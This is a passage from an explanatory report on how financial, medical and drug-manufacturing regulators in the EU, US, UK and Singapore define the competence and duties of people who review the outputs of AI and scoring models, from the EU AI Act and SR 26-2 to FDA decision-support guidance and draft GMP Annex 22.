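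The amending regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the provider's duties for AI in regulated products, including those in Article 14, where product law protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital will still have to assign competent overseers even if the Commission relaxes the design rules for the device.

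### What happened to the duty on AI literacy

Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to attend to their staff's AI literacy, whether or not a system is high-risk. The 2026 changes weakened this duty but did not remove it, although summaries disagree about whether it still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* compares the original article with the new one. The original required firms to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Firms must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and the adopted text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

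The confusion probably comes from earlier drafts. One text from the Council of the European Union would have amended Article 4 to place the requirement on the member states and the Commission. The final version requires member states and the Commission to support firms' efforts, and the Commission to publish practical examples, but firms keep their own obligation.

The change leaves the standard for overseers of high-risk systems as it was. The sentence about not guaranteeing any level of AI literacy applies only to the duty in Article 4, and the European Union did not change the wording on competence in Article 26. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 4 with a short online course for all staff and still breach Article 26 if the officers who oversee its scoring model learned nothing more about the model.

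### Guidelines and standards

The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on complying with the duties is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft therefore does not tell a bank how to choose or train its overseers. In the later guidance, the Commission already had to explain the requirements on system design, including Article 14. The amending regulation requires it to explain Article 26 as well, but sets no deadline for this part.

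Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The two bodies announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

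Only one standard, EN 18286 on providers' quality management systems, was in place by late October 2026. It became applicable on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until October 7. DIN's table of contents for the draft lists retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring as the categories of oversight. It also has headings on overloaded overseers, training material and testing for automation bias. Testing for this bias would go further than the awareness of it that Article 14 mentions. The only heading on reviewers' competency is in the part on remote biometric identification.

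The draft is also aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Any test for automation bias is therefore likely to examine the product rather than a particular bank's loan officers. Until the standards are ready, firms can consult national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which offers practical recommendations from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

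### What "necessary competence" leaves open

The Act does not define competence. The closest it comes is a statement in its preamble that overseers need "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, which someone could have without knowing anything about lending. The loan officer who noticed the missing card limit needed to know both how the model handles missing data and how to read a credit report, and the Act does not specify how much of either is necessary. It also does not require a qualification, a minimum amount of training or any test of whether the overseer can recognise a wrong output.

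There are good reasons not to prescribe a qualification. The same article applies to loan officers, emergency dispatchers and radiologists, and no single qualification would suit them all. Doctors already need a licence, which a general rule on AI could only duplicate or contradict. Systems also change faster than legislation, so a syllabus written in 2024 might have prepared people for software that nobody uses any more. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement oversight, as SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) shows. If the law required a certificate, many firms would probably do no more than obtain it.

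These arguments are convincing about what an overseer should know, but weaker about what a firm should have to prove. A law can let the deployer choose the people and their training and still require evidence that those people can find errors. A bank could give its officers files with known mistakes and record how many they caught, whatever their qualifications. The Act does not require this, so each deployer will first decide what competence is necessary, and may not learn whether the authority agrees until something goes wrong.

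## What do financial supervisors expect of human reviewers?

Financial supervisors set expectations for checking models long before the EU adopted the AI Act. Most of these expectations apply to validators, who check the model itself. Supervisors have written much less about people who check individual cases, such as a loan officer reviewing an application or an analyst investigating a suspicious payment.

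### Effective challenge

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on models, which banks call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. Its central idea was effective challenge, the expert criticism of models described earlier, which the agencies said depends on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026, and lists the three conditions as expertise, independence and standing.

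In the earlier loan example, a validator with the right expertise would ask how the model handles a card limit that another lender has not reported, then recalculate the scores under a different assumption and count how many applicants cross the cut-off. This takes statistical skill and some knowledge of how credit bureaus collect data. SR 26-2 refers to technical knowledge and modelling expertise but does not name a qualification.

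Independence means that validators can stay objective, for instance because they lose nothing by finding a fault. In 2011 the agencies looked for independence in the separation of validators from developers, in pay and in the bank's culture. They now put less weight on structure, saying that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. They still want clear responsibilities where developers and validators have conflicting incentives.

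A validator also needs enough influence to get the model changed. If the head of lending can launch the model despite the validator's objections, the validator's report shows that the bank knew about the fault but doesn't get it fixed. According to the 2011 guidance, this influence comes from formal authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management.

A loan officer who reviews automated decisions needs much the same incentives, competence and influence as someone who reviews models. The Polish employment advisers had no influence because their managers forbade overrides, and Robodebt's volume targets gave staff an incentive not to look closely. But the US agencies wrote the idea of effective challenge for model reviewers, and have not set out a matching standard for staff who review individual files.

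### What SR 26-2 changed

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually numerous or complex, or that do business outside traditional community banking. The FDIC had applied the 2011 guidance to banks with more than $1 billion in assets. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is addressed to every institution the FDIC oversees but repeats the $30 billion figure. How closely anyone checks a scoring model may therefore depend on the size of the bank, even though small and large banks can buy the same model. For models bought from a vendor, the agencies still recommend validation and continued monitoring, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

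The new text is also less strict about timing. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the frequency vary with the model's purpose and method and with practical constraints. A bank may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, as long as the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use.

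A 2021 rule already barred examiners from treating supervisory guidance as binding, and SR 26-2 repeats the point, so the promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance is a smaller change than it seems. Examiners cannot object just because nobody validated a model. They have to show that the lack of validation led to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The most important loss for case reviewers is probably a passage on overrides. In 2011 the agencies told banks to evaluate why staff overrode a model and to track how the overridden cases turned out. They said a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed revision. The monitoring section of SR 26-2 omits this guidance. The agencies now encourage model users to give developers feedback and to supplement a model's output with other information.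 The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

### Testing judgment against outcomes

In SR 26-2, the agencies recommend that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, its outputs be compared with what later happened to see how good that judgment was. This advice is meant for the model's builders, such as someone who decided how many points an applicant gets for a steady job, but a bank could usefully test its case reviewers, such as loan officers, in the same way.

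Suppose the officers approve 200 applicants in one year whom the model recommended declining, and the model predicts that 10% of them will default. If 12 default instead of the predicted 20, the officers have probably recognised good borrowers whom the model misjudged. If the prediction were correct and the defaults were independent, 12 or fewer borrowers would default only about 3% of the time.

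This comparison does not work for refusals. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the bank rarely learns whether the refusal was a mistake. An officer who wrongly refuses good borrowers causes no defaults, so he or she may look more careful than a colleague who approves them.

Under SR 26-2, internal auditors, where a bank involves them, judge whether its management of models is rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. They generally do not repeat the validator's work. For the missing card limit, an internal auditor might ask whether the validators tested how the model handles blank fields, and whether anyone acted on the result.

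### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. A footnote calls both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves the choice of controls to each bank's risk management. Suppose the bank gives its loan officers a generative tool that summarises credit reports. If a summary doesn't mention the missing card limit, the officer may never notice the error, and SR 26-2's guidance on validation doesn't apply to the tool. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out such concerns themselves.

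When the OCC announced the new guidance in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), it said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. A later OCC report, covered in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, still described the request as planned. Such a request only collects views, so any new guidance would take longer.

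Brokers have more guidance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, publishes an annual report to help them identify risks and choose controls. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA recommended in the December 2025 edition that firms using generative AI review prompts and outputs over time, log them, and record which version of a model they used and when. It also recommended having people in the loop who regularly check for errors or bias.

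In the same edition, FINRA mostly raised questions about AI agents. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, FINRA saw risks that agents might act without human sign-off, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or be hard to audit. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. DLA Piper (2025) infers that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality control, although FINRA's own wording is that firms "may want to consider" such steps for agents. The next edition, published in December 2026, also covers AI agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI.

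FINRA's binding rules are more specific about who does the checking. A brokerage firm must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those who oversee employees are qualified by experience or training. A registered principal, a manager who has normally passed a FINRA exam, must review the firm's securities transactions. Few financial rules tie a review to an exam. However, the exam mainly covers securities regulation, so someone could pass it without knowing how an AI agent is likely to fail.

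### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender cannot satisfy Regulation B by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The "insufficient credit standing" in the bank's earlier file would probably also be too vague.

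The official commentary on Regulation B explains where the reasons must come from if both software and a person were involved:

- If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the model scored.
- If the application passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused it, the reasons must be factors that the officer reviewed.
- If the score fell into a grey band and an officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both.

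The loan applicant's score of 672 fell into such a band. An officer who refuses this applicant must be able to say what in the file mattered to the decision, as well as what lowered the score. An officer who confirmed forty refusals in ten minutes has no reason of their own to give, but one who noticed how much of the applicant's income went on repayments could cite excessive obligations in relation to income, which is one of Regulation B's sample reasons.

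The reasons must be the real ones, but this duty does not require the lender to check the facts behind them. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that high card use lowered the score, even if the card looked nearly full only because its limit was missing. Still, the notice gives the applicant a chance to find the error. A refused applicant can also get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and dispute mistakes in it. The cardholder may be best placed to spot the missing limit because they know what it is.

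Under a new EU consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from November 20, 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention if a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. This includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that were not solely automated, so applicants can use it even if an officer has already read their file. The directive also requires lenders' staff to have appropriate, up-to-date knowledge and competence.

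In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting model for unfair effects on different groups. The model used the default rate at the applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that some of the company's refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep written policies on their use.

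The alleged fault was in the model, and an officer looking at a single application, with one college and one default rate, would probably not have noticed it.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also use software to look for signs of money laundering. A typical rule flags a customer who makes several cash deposits just below the amount that a bank must report. An analyst then examines the alert. If the customer runs a restaurant that takes in about that much each weekend, the analyst may close the alert and record why. If no innocent explanation fits, the analyst passes the case on, and the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report. In the United States, the bank must normally file within 30 days of detecting the facts.

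In its cover letter to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, so the general guidance now covers a statistical model that ranks customers by risk. It probably does not cover the cash deposit rule, because SR 26-2 excludes processes that follow fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Bank Secrecy Act still requires banks to arrange independent testing of their whole anti-money-laundering programme.

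The federal manual for bank examiners calls for enough analysts with the necessary experience, continuing training and the tools to research a case. It also warns banks not to tailor the number of alerts solely to the staff they have.

According to the Department of Justice, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts between 2009 and 2014 based on its staffing levels rather than the riskiness of the transactions. When employees tested transactions that fell below the alert thresholds and found that many were suspicious, the bank ended the tests and kept the caps. In 2018 its parent company agreed to pay $613 million in penalties to several authorities.

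The analysts at U.S. Bank could have handled every alert perfectly and still missed these transactions, because the software never showed them. The loan officers in the earlier example likewise don't see applications that score below 660. U.S. Bank had a simple way to measure the problem, which was to have people review a sample from below the threshold.

### What other authorities say about skill

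The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has taken a broader approach than the US banking agencies. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS issued guidelines on October 7, 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those on controls and capability apply a year later.

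In its November 2025 draft, MAS asked firms to account for automation bias and decision fatigue in reviewers, and to document human interventions, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026). MAS also wanted firms to review their human oversight controls regularly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, and to have adequate people, skills and training, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. The final wording may differ.

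Under the draft, a firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* describes reliance as the degree of human involvement or oversight in the process. In its AI bulletin, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state insurance regulators, similarly lets controls depend partly on how far people are involved in the final decision. Lighter controls make sense if the reviewer catches errors, but a firm can also lower its risk rating, and so the controls it needs, by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

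MAS plans to consult on further guidance for AI agents in 2027. In July 2026, it published a white paper with banks and technology firms on software checkpoints for these agents. The agents act too fast for practical human oversight, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks, set out its principles for models in 2023. They apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Like SR 11-7, the principles focus on validators, and the PRA expects a senior manager to be accountable. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, has mostly relied on its general rules rather than writing special ones for AI. One general rule requires banks to employ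 people with the skills, knowledge and expertise needed for their responsibilities, and it covers loan officers as well as validators.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) comes closest to describing the loan officer's work. Its lending guidelines, which took effect in 2021, specifically address automated credit decisions. A bank should understand its model's method, data, assumptions and limitations, and provide for overrides and for referring difficult cases to someone more senior. The guidelines also have a section on the skills of staff who grant and monitor credit.

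In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion explaining how existing insurance law applies to AI, mainly to systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as those that price car insurance. In December 2023, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a bulletin asking each insurer for a written programme to govern its use of AI. About half the states had issued the bulletin to their insurers by late 2025.

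| Authority | What it asks of the reviewer's skill | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies, SR 26-2 | Validators need expertise suited to a critical and objective challenge | No criticism for departing from it alone |
| FINRA, rule on supervision | People who oversee others' work must be qualified by experience or training | Binding |
| MAS, 2025 draft | Firms need adequate people, skills and training | Guidelines, which MAS can weigh when it assesses a firm |
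| PRA, 2023 principles | Validators need technical expertise and enough standing to challenge | Supervisory expectation |
| FCA, general rule on staff | Employees need the skills, knowledge and expertise for their responsibilities | Binding |
| EBA, lending guidelines | Credit staff need suitable experience, skills and training | Banks must make every effort to comply |
| EIOPA, 2025 opinion | Staff need training suited to their role in overseeing AI | Addressed to national supervisors |
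| NAIC, 2023 bulletin | The insurer's programme should provide for staff training and supervision | Depends on each state |

Authorities describe reviewers' skill mainly in terms of inputs such as experience and training. None of these texts sets a minimum error detection rate or requires a firm to test reviewers on cases with known errors. A bank can therefore satisfy the EBA's section on skills with job descriptions and training records. In its draft, MAS goes somewhat further by asking firms to review their oversight controls, which would be hard to do seriously without looking at what reviewers miss.

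### How many systems decide without a person

The Bank of England and the FCA asked British financial firms about their use of AI in 2024, and 118 replied. The figures given earlier come from this survey, which found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. It classed 24% of the uses with some automated decision-making as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions by itself but refers critical or ambiguous ones to a person.

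The bank in the loan example would presumably put its scoring model in this category, because only borderline scores go to an officer. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many customers get a decision no person has looked at. The survey also counts uses rather than decisions, so a model that refuses a hundred thousand applications a year counts the same as a tool that sorts a few hundred emails.

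Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partially, largely because they had bought models from other companies. Respondents answered for their whole firms, including specialists, so a loan officer at a firm with partial understanding probably understands the model less well than the firm as a whole, but still has to decide when it is wrong.

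## What must clinicians and drug manufacturers do before acting on software's output?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person reviews everything it produces. Under American medical device law, by contrast, some software that doctors use does not count as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations and it meets three other conditions. For drug manufacturing, European regulators have drafted rules that would sometimes require firms to monitor the person who checks the software's output.

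### Four criteria for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The maker of a device may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinical decisions, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The current guidance on this exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

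- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

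The first two criteria distinguish between two kinds of data: medical information, such as a single blood glucose result, and patterns, such as a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Software that analyses a scan is therefore a device, while software that reads the radiologist's written report on the scan may not be.

The other two concern the user, who can be anyone with a state licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including physicians, practical nurses, technologists and clinical social workers. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.

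For the fourth criterion, the FDA looks at what the developer gives the user. It recommends that the developer explain in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how it was built and tested. For each patient, the software should also point out gaps, such as missing or corrupted data. Developers may choose a method other than the one the FDA recommends, but the criterion itself is law.

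### A kidney tool and a mammogram tool

In one of the FDA's examples, software reads the record of a patient with end-stage kidney failure and lists treatment options from clinical guidelines. Suppose the options are home dialysis, dialysis in a clinic and referral for a transplant. The screen shows the guideline each option comes from and the facts about the patient that match its criteria. It also shows that the record contains no recent heart test. The doctor can read the guideline, order the test and rule out the transplant if the heart is too weak.

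This software is not a device because it uses no images or signals, works with medical information, offers a professional several options and shows the basis for each. The FDA also expects the intended user to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines.

The FDA classes another tool as a device, although its users also have the time and training. The tool reads a patient's record, including the report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites but gives no breakdown of them by site, breast density or ethnicity. The developer also does not adequately disclose which facts the software takes from the record, and the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendations.

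Suppose the tool suggests only routine screening for a woman with very dense breasts. Her doctor can't tell whether the software took density into account, or whether the training cases included many women like her. The doctor could still work out the right follow-up from the record, but that would be a fresh assessment, not a review of the recommendation. The tool fails only the fourth criterion, so the developer could presumably take it out of device regulation by supplying the missing information, without improving its recommendations.

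In both examples, the classification depends on what the developer provides, not on whether doctors read it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether their approach meets the fourth criterion. It sets no detection rate, and a tool can remain exempt even if every doctor at a hospital accepts the first option on every list.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

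In its earlier guidance, from September 2022, the FDA read the third criterion more strictly. According to King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, software failed this criterion if it gave a risk score, time-critical advice or only one option. The law firm objected that the statute refers simply to recommendations. The FDA was presumably concerned that a single answer directs the doctor's judgment, but the number of options is a rough measure of that. The FDA accepts ranked lists, and a hurried doctor can take the first item on one as easily as a lone suggestion.

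The FDA issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the lack of a comment period unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency kept its reading of the statute, under which software that gives one specific answer fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

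Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the requirements without a new law. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can often choose among several.

Most software for urgent decisions remains regulated, even though the FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency still matters under the fourth. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) describes it as a factor there and no longer an automatic bar. But the guidance states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that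 fails any of the four criteria remains regulated.

An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device, even though a doctor or nurse decides how to respond. According to Faruq and Deoras, the FDA will not enforce the device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will enforce them if the software uses the same information to predict a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

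### Automation bias

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently partly because of automation bias. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Citing a 2004 engineering paper, it considers the bias stronger in urgent situations because users have too little time to weigh other information.

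Showing doctors the basis for a recommendation may help them avoid errors of commission. It helps much less with errors of omission, because when the software fails to give a warning, the doctor has no basis to review. If software that checks for drug interactions misses one, for example, the doctor has to notice the danger unaided.

Whether a use counts as urgent also depends on what the developer intends, not on how busy the clinic is. A kidney specialist who has several weeks to choose a treatment is not making an urgent decision, but may have only ten minutes with the patient and no time to read a guideline. The software is still exempt, so the FDA will not have examined it before sale. The FDA expects little from human review of the sepsis alarm, so it relies more on its own oversight of that software.

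### What remains with the clinician

Doctors owe their patients the same duty of care whether or not the software is a medical device. State medical boards can discipline doctors for incompetent practice, and patients can sue for malpractice. Courts generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, so a doctor needs a better defense than that the software recommended the treatment. It is less settled how courts will treat a doctor who rejected a recommendation that turned out to be right.

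A licence shows that a clinician has medical training, but not that they know how a particular tool fails. The FDA's phrase about sufficient training refers to the guidelines or studies behind the recommendations. The kidney specialist has probably read those guidelines for years and may still not know that the software overlooks test results in scanned letters. The FDA does not ask anyone to check whether users know about such failures, so that check is left to hospitals.

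### Discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule whose section 92.210 applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers software as well as paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Hospitals that use such tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

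Kidney medicine shows why this duty can't rest with the doctor who sees the patient. For years, a standard formula for kidney function adjusted for race in a way that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. Experts recommended a formula without the adjustment in 2021. A doctor looking at one patient's result would have seen a plausible number, so someone at the hospital had to find out which of its tools used race and how that affected patients' chances of a transplant.

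Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on June 2, does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions.

Enforcement may still weaken. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that ends HHS's use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Biased software usually does harm in this way, because developers seldom set out to disadvantage anyone. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination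 comes from Title VI, but it is unclear how far the change affects section 92.210.

The section does not require training. A hospital could satisfy it with a small team that examines the tools, even if the doctors who use them never learn what the team found.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

Training for users is one of the seven parts of *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, voluntary guidance that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The other six are governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias.

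Hospitals should appoint someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI, and keep the board informed. They should ask each vendor how it tested its tool, and then keep testing the tool locally, for instance by comparing its outputs with known values. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. If the kidney software started listing transplants for patients who could not survive one, the hospital should record a safety event and could report it confidentially to an outside body.

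The guidance asks hospitals to define and document how users will get information about a tool and training specific to their role. Hospitals should also consider whether staff need training before a tool comes into use and again later. The guidance names overreliance on AI as a risk, but it neither asks hospitals to test whether trained clinicians notice wrong outputs nor describes how clinicians should check an output.

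In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. It is open to any healthcare organisation but does not cover individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. One of its five areas covers education and training. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that assessors may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI.

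### Annex 22 and drug factories

Drug manufacturers have long had to prove that their staff are qualified. American and European manufacturing rules require training suited to each person's tasks. In the EU, a Qualified Person must also certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can sell it, and the law prescribes the degree and practical experience that person needs.

In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, which would add a section on AI to the EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice. European medicines inspectors drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The draft, also published as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly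 affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

For critical uses, the draft accepts only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input, because a model that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passes testing. The draft says generative AI should not be used for critical purposes, even with a human reviewer. For non-critical uses, such as drafting routine correspondence, a manufacturer may use it if staff with adequate qualifications and training are always responsible for checking that the output is suitable. The draft calls this a human-in-the-loop.

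### When a firm tests the model less

The draft also describes a human-in-the-loop for critical uses, where a model informs an operator's decision. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera model to replace inspectors who sort good glass vials from defective ones by eye. The model must perform at least as well as the inspectors did, so the manufacturer has to know how many defective vials they found. None of the rules for banks or hospitals described so far requires a firm to measure its people in this way.

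The manufacturer could instead test the model less thoroughly and let an operator decide about each vial. It would have to define the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process", and keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the model was tested, someone may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

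"Every output" includes the vials the model accepts. If the operator checked only the rejected vials, a cracked vial that the model accepted would leave the factory.

A financial firm could reduce its controls under the Singaporean draft by adding a reviewer. Under the draft Annex 22, a firm that relies on a person to make up for less testing takes on new duties concerning that person's work. Annex 22 doesn't specify how far testing must be reduced before these duties apply, so a firm and an inspector could disagree about whether they do.

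It also does not specify how to monitor an operator. One model is existing EU guidance on sterile medicines, which says that people who inspect vials by eye should requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, under conditions that take line speed and fatigue into account.

Even that test may not be enough, because automation bias affects inspectors who see a vial after the model has accepted it, but not those who see it with no suggestion. A manufacturer would learn more by showing inspectors defective vials that the model had wrongly accepted. The draft does not mention automation bias.

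### Is Annex 22 final?

Annex 22 is not final. The consultation closed on October 7, 2025, and no adopted text had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a report by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. An IntuitionLabs article updated on October 19 still treated the annex as a draft.

The part on generative AI may change. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use, without bans on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop on the annex on June 30 and July 1, 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the exclusion. If the final version allows generative AI in critical uses, it will probably have to cover reviewers in more detail, because a single test reveals less about a model whose answers vary.

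Until then, manufacturers must follow the existing Annex 11 on computerised systems, as the software vendor Scilife points out. Scilife also reports that in April 2026 the FDA devoted a separate section of a warning letter to a manufacturer's inappropriate use of AI, so existing rules on drug production can already apply to AI.

### Able to check, or known to have checked

The FDA's exemption depends on whether a professional could check the software's output, while Annex 22, where it relies on an operator, requires evidence that a trained person did check it. A hospital that applied Annex 22's approach to its kidney software would record which doctor reviewed each list and regularly test whether doctors noticed incorrect lists. Under the FDA's approach, a factory would need inspectors who could see why the model had accepted a vial, but it might never find out whether they had checked.

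Some of this difference comes from the work. A laboratory can establish whether a vial is cracked, and an inspector sees thousands of nearly identical vials. Patients differ, the best treatment may depend on what the patient wants, and nobody learns how the other option would have turned out. It would be hard to monitor doctors as closely as vial inspectors because there is often no correct answer to measure them against. This argument is weaker for tasks such as reading mammograms, where a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the reading was right.

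The two authorities also regulate different organisations. The FDA's exemption concerns developers, who sell to many hospitals and have no say in how doctors spend their time. A drug manufacturer employs the operator who checks its model, so it can train that person, set the pace of work and measure the results. A hospital has similar control over many of its clinicians, but only the Joint Commission, in voluntary guidance, asks it to train them on the tools they use.

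## Who may deny care when an algorithm recommends it?

American health insurers employ clinicians to check denials that software recommends. The law often specifies who these reviewers must be, usually licensed professionals with relevant expertise. In lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, patients allege that software made the decisions anyway.

### Denials on medical grounds

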